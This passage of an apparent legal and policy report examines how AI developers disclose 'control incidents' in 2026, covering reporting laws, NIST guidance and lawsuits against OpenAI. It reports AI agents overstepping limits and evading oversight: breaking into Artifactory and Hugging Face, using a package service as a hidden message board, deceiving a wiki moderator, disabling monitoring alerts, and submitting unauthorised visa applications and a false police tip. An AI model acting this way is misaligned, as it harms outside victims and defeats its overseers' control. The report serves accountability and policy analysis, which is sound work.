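| California, 24 hours | No | n/a | No | n/a |
| New York, 72 hours (had it been in force) | Arguable but unlikely | 23 July | Very unlikely | 24 June |
| EU code, 5 days | Yes, on the code's wording | 25 July | Doubtful | 26 June |
| EU AI Act without the code | Arguable | "Without undue delay" | Doubtful | "Without undue delay" |

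The only clause in California's law that could cover the Hugging Face breach is the one on deceptive models, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars. OpenAI's agents got around its controls by taking over Artifactory and using it to reach the internet. It is less clear whether they deceived OpenAI. Exploiting a software flaw is not in itself deception, though using a package service as a hidden message board is closer to it.

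OpenAI could also point out that the agents were taking part in an evaluation. This defence is weaker, because ExploitGym tests whether models can attack assigned targets and was not designed to provoke them into evading their own developer. The main obstacle to applying the clause is its last part, which would require the break-in to demonstrate a materially greater risk of something that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than a billion dollars' worth of property. Some security experts might argue that it did, but OpenAI could reasonably dispute that.

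The clause fits the wiki incident even less well. The agents discussed how to get round OpenAI's restrictions, but they deceived the wiki's moderator rather than the developer. Fischer and Presta concluded that no breakout so far had clearly met the definition in any of the three state laws.

Under the European code, a cyberattack on another company's production systems is fairly clearly a serious cybersecurity breach. But Fischer and Presta note that the definition of a serious incident in the Act behind the code arguably does not cover the Hugging Face breach, which caused no death, injury or disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. OpenAI could also argue that the Act excludes research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. That exclusion might cover the internal prototype,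 but it applies less clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did not describe as unreleased.

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Other developers will take different lessons depending on whether the fault was lateness or missing content. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, when the first report was already due. It may therefore find it easier to penalise shortcomings in the updates OpenAI owed later in August and in September than in the first report.

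The deadline could also be counted from 5 July, when OpenAI's responders discovered the attack on Artifactory. If they already had good reason to suspect OpenAI's agents, and if an attack on OpenAI's own service counts as a serious breach, the European report was due on 10 July, one day before the agents entered Hugging Face. A regulator probably could not have acted on it overnight. But to write it, someone at OpenAI would have had to set out the chain of events, including the agents' use of Artifactory to exchange messages.

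The wiki incident is hard to classify as a serious cybersecurity breach because it involved no break-in, and it fits the other European categories no better. The Commission still received a report about it, which OpenAI may have filed as a precaution or only after Reuters published the story.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI chose to publish a statement on 21 July, before any of the deadlines in the table for notifying a regulator. In the wiki case, the laws probably did not require a report, and the public learned of the incident from journalists.

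### Where a report goes after it arrives

The public may learn nothing about an incident even when a developer reports it on time, as required. The California Legislature exempted critical safety incident reports from the state's public records law, reasoning that they may contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The act does not mention sharing it with the victim or with another developer that may be running the same faulty test.

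Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. If it reviews an incident just after one report comes out, the public may wait almost twelve months for the next. Readers will then learn that some developer had an incident of a certain kind, which is of little use to somebody trying to find out whether an agent was on their server. Because so few companies are covered, the office may also have to make the figures even less detailed to keep them anonymous.

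The same office must accept reports from members of the public. In principle, the DSEwiki moderator could have filed one, but the form requires an explanation of why the event is a critical safety incident, and a moderator deleting what looked like spam could not have given that explanation.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. The code requires signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when needed to manage serious risks, but it has no similar requirement for incident reports.

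Companies can, however, make some promises legally enforceable without intending to. California requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they will respond to critical safety incidents. A developer that breaks its own framework can face the same $1 million penalty as one that fails to report. If OpenAI put a deadline for public notices in its California framework, the attorney general could probably enforce it. OpenAI set out its six-day and twelve-day targets in a separate misalignment framework, where they are much less likely to be legally binding.

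### Ten practices for control incidents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* on 16 October 2026, jointly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). This voluntary US government guidance covers many of the events the state laws miss. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision. It uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

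| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. testing and protecting the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and keeping evidence; 6. stopping the activity |
| Recover | 7. Checking containment before restarting agents |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. notifying the government; 10. sharing information publicly |

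In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system is the target, whereas in a control incident, an AI system is the source because it broke its operator's limits without being told to. The two can overlap, as they did at Hugging Face. The agencies also give examples that involve no hacking, such as an agent that contacts outsiders or makes payments without permission, or moves machinery in ways nobody approved.

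DSEwiki fits this definition easily. So do the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted to the State Department, as Hoefer observes.

A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An example is an agent that searches its test environment for a way out and finds none. A company would previously have treated this as a research matter, but the agencies now encourage companies to report it to the government.

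#### Who speaks, when and to whom

National Law Review reports advice that developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited. They should also share lessons with others who help build and run the system, including contractors that evaluate models and companies that supply infrastructure. Irregular's other clients would have benefited from such sharing in July.

Developers should first meet any legal duty to report, including duties to CISA and law enforcement. They should then volunteer further information about control incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. A voluntary report should describe what the agent did without permission and why, as well as which systems it compromised. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach would have met this standard in August but not on 21 July, when OpenAI could have described what the agent did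 but was wrong about why.

The advice on timing is much vaguer, and accounts of the tenth practice do not quite agree. The Vanguard USA describes it as calling for public sharing where appropriate and as early as feasible. In National Law Review's summary, companies should share information publicly when and where they are required to, in line with any timelines. Neither version gives a number of days, but the first encourages companies to publish even if no law requires it, while the second adds little to existing duties.

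The practices also do little to settle who approves a public statement. National Law Review describes senior leaders deciding whether the risk is acceptable before a training run or test starts or resumes. The preparations include severity scores, drills, independent auditors and a channel for outsiders to report problems. Such a channel could have helped the RubyGems team, who did not know whom to ask about the packages flooding their service.

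Separate US advice on communicating about outages is more useful for drafting a public notice. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, organisations should share confirmed facts early, state what they do not yet know, avoid marketing language, and put a time on every update, even if there is nothing new to report. They should also coordinate with the government or the police before naming a culprit. Hugging Face's first notice followed most of these recommendations, though not when it guessed about the model. OpenAI's invitation to apply for its cyber products went against the advice to avoid marketing language.

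#### What victims get from it

The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar complains that the agencies addressed the companies whose agents escape and largely overlooked the organisations those agents reach. By his count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, and about half affected an outsider. He sells security services to potential victims, and he says little about the eighth practice, which concerns affected parties. But that practice covers only how developers should treat victims and includes no guidance on what victims should do.

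He recommends that organisations keep the logs of their own systems out of any agent's reach, and for long enough to check what an agent did, because an agent's account of its actions is only a claim. OpenAI notified Services Australia 84 days after the breach. An organisation that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had no logs of the breach to check that notice against.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST intends to update its core guidance on responding to incidents, possibly with one part on cybersecurity and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The plans follow a workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST will also examine what information companies should share about AI incidents, work that could eventually lead to a standard form for notices.

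The voluntary practices could become binding through state law. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document as a substitute for the state's own reporting rules if the document's standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses the substitute then breaks state law if it fails to follow the guidance. New York's office can also approve federal alternatives, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The October practices look unlikely to qualify because "as early as feasible" is not equivalent to a deadline of 15 days, let alone 72 hours, though a later version with a deadline might.

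### The White House asks for immediate disclosure

A week before the practices came out, the White House had taken a stricter position. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip on 9 October, the Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm.

"Immediately" is stricter than any deadline in the state or European rules, but less precise. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic could have argued that it complied because it told the police within days of finding the tip, while the White House could have argued that it was more than ten weeks late. The demand also created no new law, so a developer that ignored it could not be fined under a reporting statute. It would still risk the administration's displeasure, which may matter a good deal to a company seeking federal contracts.

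On 15 October, at its first formal meeting, the Force assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Hoefer writes that the Force is looking at incidents broadly, including jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions. But the agencies' practices cover only cases where the agent itself does something it shouldn't. A developer might therefore have to report the same week's events to two parts of the government under two definitions.

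Michael's task is to get information to officials through reports to a regulator, and a company could comply fully without the public hearing anything. His department also buys AI, so he would receive reports about its present or future suppliers. This gives him a reason to want full information, but perhaps also a reason to keep some of it private.

On 30 November, Fischer and Presta wrote that companies still decided how, when and what to report, and that no federal law clearly required them to report a breakout. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September accepted four layers of controls and audits, but the accord is also voluntary.

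### Bills that would add a deadline

Several proposals in Congress would replace some of this discretion with a duty to report. According to Merken and Scarcella, one bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, including attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. It would probably cover the wiki incident, which the state laws miss. However, Merken and Scarcella do not mention a deadline for telling the public about such behaviour.

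Another Senate proposal would require companies to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm, and would let the Secretary of Commerce ask for evidence. This might encourage better monitoring, and so earlier detection of incidents, but the proposal would not specify when a company must disclose them.

A third bill would give large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA. A developer could avoid this duty by not selling to the Pentagon, and one that does sell to it could still avoid reporting an episode like DSEwiki by classifying it as research.

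California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These definitions determine which companies the law covers. The California Legislature did not ask the department to review the definition of a critical safety incident or to consider a deadline for public notices. The law has not covered any breakout so far because of how it defines a critical safety incident. The department could still raise either subject, but to act on it, legislators would have to go beyond the review they ordered.

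Researchers have also called for broader reporting. Hoefer cites work by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, that recommends including near misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports. The main argument for keeping reports confidential is that it encourages candour, so this proposal is in tension with the demand for public deadlines.

### Confidential reports and public notices

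The case for confidentiality is strongest for near misses and technical detail. A company that expects every report to become public will report fewer close calls and describe them more guardedly. A report that turns out to be wrong also does less damage when only a regulator reads it, so a company can report earlier. Aviation has relied on confidential reporting for decades. Pilots in the United States can report mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot files within ten days. The government investigates accidents in public, however.

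Confidential reports help outsiders only if the authority passes on the information they need. Suppose, in a made-up example, that 50 incidents occur in a year, and that developers would report 40% of them if reports were public and 80% if reports were confidential. Everyone would learn of 20 incidents under public reporting, while the authority would learn of 40 under confidential reporting. The authority would then have to warn potential victims about more than 20 of those 40 for confidentiality to leave them better off. California has not created a way to warn potential victims about incidents reported confidentially.

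An authority may also be slow to pass on warnings. Services Australia took four days to pass on a notice about its own website, and a state emergency office probably would not relay warnings about other people's systems much faster. Outsiders can correct a report if it is public. Four researchers with a search script found out more about DSEwiki than OpenAI had told Congress, and they could not have helped a regulator that kept its file confidential.

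Legislators could make part of an incident report public and keep the rest confidential. Most of what California's form already asks for could go on a public website within days without helping an attacker: the date, a plain sentence about what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A law could require the developer to publish this information, omitting the victim's name where necessary, while keeping the logs, the technical flaw and the staff's explanations confidential. The law would also need a lower threshold than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Unauthorised access to someone else's system would be a reasonable starting point.

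## Legal exposure from disclosure and from silence

A developer that publishes more than the reporting laws require gives its opponents material to use against it in court. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach and related incidents, drawing partly on the company's own disclosures, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta cited two of them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026): an October report that agents OpenAI used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and research published a month later that found more capable models are harder to supervise.

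A lawyer who had urged OpenAI to say less could point to those passages. But in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state also accuses the company of refusing to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

### Allegations so far

By mid-November no court had ruled on any of the claims about these incidents.

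| Who acted | When in 2026 | What they did | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 state attorneys general | Early August | Told OpenAI to preserve evidence | A demand, with no lawsuit attached |
| California | September to November | Investigated, served a subpoena, then sued OpenAI | Allegations |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Confirmed 30 September | Opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and others | No violation announced |
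| Public Citizen and other nonprofits | 12 November | Sued five developers to stop them building more capable models | Allegations |

Senator Josh Hawley has also opened an investigation into OpenAI. He cannot impose a penalty, but a company's answers to Senate investigators can be used as evidence in other proceedings.

MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported the states' letter two weeks after OpenAI's first statement. The states told OpenAI to keep everything "relating in any way to" the July intrusion. They also demanded that OpenAI protect employees who report harmful conduct and stop the tests until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. That announcement wrongly says OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, which was running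 in an internal test. US companies generally have to keep relevant records once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, so OpenAI probably had this duty before the letter arrived.

California served its subpoena around 30 September as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In the complaint seven weeks later, the state said OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general's office.

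The state also revealed that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which NPR reported was more than the company had told the public. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta calls the breach "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 break-ins. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were cases OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI could have published the total and explained what counted as losing control before its opponent in a lawsuit revealed the number.

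Some of the state's claims need checking against the record. According to OpenAI's published account, its own staff found the stolen credentials first, and Hugging Face then helped confirm the connection. The state, however, writes that OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told the company about the attack.

The financial penalties depend on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has named as defendants. Each would owe $200,000 for 80 violations. If the court instead counted every customer misled about safety as a violation, and there were 200,000 of them, each defendant would owe $500 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models.

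The complaint's caption cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, the incident-reporting act, so a developer with no duty to report an incident under it may still have to defend its conduct in court.

### Why counsel may want to wait

In US courts, a company usually cannot exclude its own public statements as hearsay when an opponent offers them as evidence. Opponents can also use them before trial. In a suit filed in June, before the Hugging Face breach, the Florida Attorney General's Office wrote that it knew of OpenAI's public statements first-hand and was alleging everything else on "information and belief".

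Lawyers worry particularly about explanations of how a company could have prevented an incident. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove negligence, because that would discourage repairs, but many courts let them use an analysis written after the incident. A plaintiff would want a jury to see OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring would have triggered an alert before the Hugging Face breach.

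Early accounts can also conflict. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported in July that OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset that abused its data-processing pipeline. The companies may have been describing different steps in one attack, but a lawyer could still question a witness about the difference.

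These are good reasons to write a notice carefully but much weaker reasons to publish nothing, because the other side in a lawsuit can demand logs, messages and testimony. Published reports can also help the defence. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered the California suit partly by citing the technical and independent reports the company had published.

Delaying disclosure creates liability of its own in four common situations: a law or contract sets a deadline, someone suffers harm that a warning would have prevented, an earlier statement has become misleading, or investigators are already asking questions. Outside those situations, American law rarely punishes a company just for staying silent.

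### Uber and the FTC

In November 2016 hackers told Uber that they had copied data about roughly 57 million passengers and drivers. Ten days earlier, Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, had testified to the FTC, which was investigating a previous breach. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report flaws. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements which falsely stated that they had taken no data. Uber told the public about the breach a year later, under a new chief executive.

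A federal jury in San Francisco convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision of a felony, or concealing a serious crime committed by someone else. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025, rejecting his argument that the agreements had made the hackers' access lawful after the fact. Uber had paid $148 million in 2018 to settle with the states over its late notice.

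Sullivan's crime was hiding a breach from an agency that was investigating his company's security, not failing to publish it. The case does not create a general duty for AI developers to announce incidents, but it shows that silence becomes riskier once an inquiry opens. A manager at OpenAI or Anthropic who found a new incident now and deliberately kept it from the FTC would face a far greater personal risk than one who stayed quiet about the same incident in the spring.

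Misprision, unlike obstruction, requires an underlying federal felony. It fits AI incidents less well because there may be no such felony if an agent broke into a system without any person intending it.

### SolarWinds and its first notice

SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, learned on 12 December 2020 that attackers had hidden malicious code in its updates. It told investors two days later. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown. The SEC claimed, among other things, that the first notice described something as merely possible when SolarWinds knew it had already happened to some customers.

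Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He found that the notice, read as a whole, conveyed the seriousness of the attack, given how little time the company had had. He also dismissed the claims about press releases, blog posts, risk warnings to investors and internal accounting controls.

The judge let the SEC proceed with its fraud claims about a "security statement" on the SolarWinds website. SolarWinds described good password practices and access controls in the statement, and the SEC alleged that Brown and others knew this was false. The SEC permanently dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

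For an AI developer, the SolarWinds case suggests that an early, incomplete notice can hold up in court if it gives a fair picture of what the company knows. General promises about security may carry more legal risk. California similarly accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that its experimental tests ran under strict control and constant oversight when they did not. SolarWinds's win is of limited help to OpenAI because it came before one trial judge applying securities law, and California's unfair competition law does not generally require the state to prove intent to deceive.

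### Capital One's forensic report

After a 2019 breach that exposed data on about 100 million Americans, the bank Capital One had its outside law firm hire the security company Mandiant to investigate. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. Capital One claimed *legal privilege*, which lets a company refuse to give opponents in court certain communications with lawyers and work prepared for litigation.

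A magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's investigation report in May 2020, and a district judge agreed the following month. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and had first paid for the investigation out of a retainer it classed as a business expense. It had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned a very similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit.

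An AI developer can't assume that a technical investigation becomes secret just because a lawyer commissioned it. Engineers need to know how an agent escaped before they can safely restart a test, and victims need some of the same information. A court may well treat a report that serves those purposes as an ordinary business document.

After its 2013 data breach, the retailer Target ran two investigations, one for ordinary business purposes and one to help its lawyers. In 2015 a court ruled that legal privilege protected most of the second from disclosure. A developer could likewise keep a factual record for engineers, victims and regulators, separate from advice on its legal position. Privilege would cover what an engineer told a lawyer, but the developer couldn't use it to hide what the engineer saw. So privilege is a poor reason to hold back a first notice that gives only the date, the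 model and the system it entered.

### Negligence, and access that nobody intended

Anyone suing for negligence has to show that the developer owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and caused their loss. The warnings of May and June would help a plaintiff argue that OpenAI could have foreseen the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", while the state called it "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

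A late warning can support a second claim, even if the developer was not at fault for the break-in. Suppose a victim loses $20,000 a day because someone is using its stolen passwords. If the developer waits 29 days after recording the incident, as OpenAI did before it wrote to Services Australia, the victim loses $580,000 during the delay. The victim would have to prove that it would have acted on an earlier warning. Even then, the claim may fail because American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases between strangers.

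Computer-crime law is harder to apply. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. At Hugging Face, the agents gained access, and no employee is known to have intended it. Merken and Scarcella report that prosecutors could still argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct.

That argument becomes stronger if agents escape again. After the first escape, staff can truthfully say that nobody expected it, but this is harder to say if they knew agents were reaching outside systems and restarted the same test without closing the route. Whether OpenAI's staff thought the route was closed when they restarted tests in July could therefore matter a great deal, and a lawyer would want to leave that kind of detail out of a public report.

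California law bars a developer being sued from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on this law in their suit. A plaintiff still has to prove the claim, including knowledge or intent if a statute requires it.

### Promises to customers and contractors

A developer can breach a contract either by disclosing an incident or by staying silent about it. Its contract with a business customer may require notice of a security incident within a few days. Its contract with a testing contractor may forbid either side to discuss the work, so publishing the contractor's name could be a breach. If the developer also wrongly blames the contractor, it may have to defend a defamation claim. Developers can avoid most of these problems by agreeing in advance what they may disclose.

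Consumers can complain about statements a company made long before an incident. Merken and Scarcella note that the FTC could act against a company for concealing known dangers or making inaccurate claims about its safeguards. The FTC has given few details of its current inquiry. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports that it concerns potential risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported the subpoenas in mid-October.

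After an incident, counsel should check the company's existing promises as well as the draft notice. If a web page says that staff monitor every test and the company has just discovered an unmonitored one, it should correct the page that day. Even an accurate notice won't help much if the old promise stays online.

### The four-day rule

Companies listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. They must decide without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, so they can't extend the deadline by postponing the decision.

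The SEC doesn't expect a company to finish its investigation before the first filing is due. If the company lacks some of the required information, it must say so in that filing and amend it within four business days of obtaining the missing facts.

Under the national-security exception, a company can delay the filing only if the US attorney general tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last up to 30 days and may be extended by up to another 30. In extraordinary national-security cases, the attorney general can add a final 60 days, for a maximum of 120. After that, only the SEC can extend the delay.

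The SEC's rule has a gap that matters for AI because it defines a cybersecurity incident by the danger to the listed company's *own* systems and information. If a listed developer's agent broke into another firm but left the developer's systems unharmed, the developer might have nothing to file. The victim might have to file instead, if it was listed and the damage was material. OpenAI is not listed, but the attack on its self-hosted Artifactory would fit the definition better than the breach of Hugging Face.

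### Anthropic's prospectus

Fraud law also applies when private companies mislead investors in private share sales. Filing for a public offering increases a company's legal exposure. Anthropic filed for one on 26 October 2026, and 93 of the filing's 335 pages describe risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

The four-day rule applies to Anthropic only once its registration takes effect. The filing has to be accurate on that date, so Anthropic must amend it if a new incident makes it materially misleading. People who buy shares under it can sue over a material falsehood or omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares can be liable too, unless they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a strong reason to ask about incidents that engineers have classified as research.

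Securities law also restricts how a company promotes itself before an offering, so cautious lawyers may want to stop all unusual announcements. These restrictions don't justify failing to telephone a victim. A short factual notice about a breach would be hard to mistake for an attempt to sell shares, especially if it doesn't praise the company's products.

Anthropic warned that its models could gain access to third-party systems, CBS News reported. A company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility, and a federal appeals court has allowed claims of that kind against Alphabet and Facebook. Anthropic reduced the risk of such a claim by citing its recent cybersecurity incidents as an example, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

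When the nonprofits sued on 12 November, they used Anthropic's own disclosure against it, quoting a filing from two days earlier that warned the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that they also relied on company leaders' public remarks about the destruction of civilisation. The newsletter thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained instead that Anthropic had played down the danger. An investor who lost money after a serious incident would probably make the same complaint.

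### One incident, three notices

In the first section's example, a developer's purchasing agent cancelled several hundred real orders at a medical distributor. By 11 March the developer had telephoned the distributor but did not know why the agent had reached the real system or whether any clinic had run short of supplies.

Suppose that by 20 April investigators have found that the developer's own staff left the connection open and that the agent ignored signs that the orders were real. Three clinics also postponed treatments between 12 and 16 March because their deliveries never came. The developer could have done one of three things on 11 March:

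- publish nothing;
- publish a confident explanation: "A contractor's error briefly exposed a real ordering system. Our model worked as intended, nobody was harmed, and the problem is fixed.";
- publish only verified facts: "On 1 March a model we were testing cancelled several hundred orders at a medical distributor. We confirmed this yesterday and told the distributor. Its customers should check their deliveries. We do not yet know the cause or whether anyone was harmed."

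| Possible claim | Silence | Confident explanation | Verified facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence in causing the cancellations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failure to warn the clinics | Yes | Yes, and the clinics may have relied on the reassurance | Weak, because the notice came before the postponed treatments |
| Defamation or breach of contract, by the contractor | No | Yes, if the notice makes it identifiable | No |
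| Misleading consumers | Only if earlier promises were false | Yes, on several points | Only if earlier promises were false |
| Misleading investors | If silence leaves an earlier statement misleading | Yes, if the errors are material | Less likely |
| Obstructing an inquiry | If staff hide the incident from investigators | If staff knowingly repeat false claims to investigators | Unlikely |

None of the notices protects the developer from the first claim, and in the third the developer admits to the clinics that the model was its own. The clinics could have established that from the logs anyway, though perhaps after months of argument. In return, the developer has a good answer to the claim that it failed to warn them.

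The second notice is worse than silence in several respects. Its most damaging claim is "Nobody was harmed", because the developer had not checked, and a clinic that read it might have stopped looking for missing orders. OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face was closer to the third notice, but its account of the agents' motive was the kind of claim made in the second. So was Anthropic's July explanation of its own incidents, which it later withdrew.

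A company might still prefer silence if it thought nobody would find out. Suppose that publishing an incident costs it $4 million in legal claims, and that concealing the incident costs it $20 million if it comes to light. Silence is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. The clinics' losses don't affect this calculation unless the clinics are likely to sue. Outsiders took four months to connect the RubyGems attack with OpenAI, so some companies might reasonably judge the chance of exposure to be low.

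### Legal protection for prompt reports

Legislators can change that calculation by making disclosure cheaper or concealment more expensive. If legal protection cuts the cost of publishing from $4 million to $2 million, silence costs less on average only when the chance of exposure is below 10%. Raising the cost of being caught from $20 million to $40 million instead has the same effect. Heavier penalties can therefore encourage disclosure without giving companies any immunity, although they may also encourage people to hide incidents more thoroughly.

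Australia's review recommended some protection from penalties for companies that report AI incidents promptly. American law contains several narrower models. Under the 2022 federal law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, the required reports and any drafts written solely to prepare them can't be used in court, but plaintiffs can still get the original logs. In aviation, people suing for damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's finding of probable cause, but they can use the facts its investigators gathered. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

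The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would have gone further by shielding developers from some lawsuits over errors made when professionals such as doctors use their products. To qualify, developers would have had to publish certain technical information. The protection would not have covered recklessness or deliberate misconduct, but it could have covered carelessness.

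Critics fear that this kind of protection would shield negligence, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose a network check costs $300,000 a year and lowers the annual chance of a serious incident by five percentage points. If an incident costs the company $10 million in damages, the check saves an average of $500,000 a year, more than it costs. If a prompt report halves the damages, the check saves only $250,000, and the company would do better to skip it and report incidents promptly.

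Legislators can protect a company's notice about an incident while leaving the company liable for the incident itself. A plaintiff could not use a prompt first notice as an admission of fault, and a regulator could not fine the company for an honest mistake that it corrected quickly. To qualify, the company should have to warn the victim first, preserve its logs and meet a fixed deadline. It should lose the protection if it made a statement it knew was false or left out a fact that the victim needed.

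Even this protection has drawbacks. Victims would lose a convenient piece of evidence, and courts would have to decide what counts as good faith, probably after reading the internal messages that companies most want to withhold. It also might not persuade cautious lawyers. California used OpenAI's reports to learn which incidents to ask about, and a rule about evidence at trial would not stop an attorney general from reading a public notice and then sending a subpoena.
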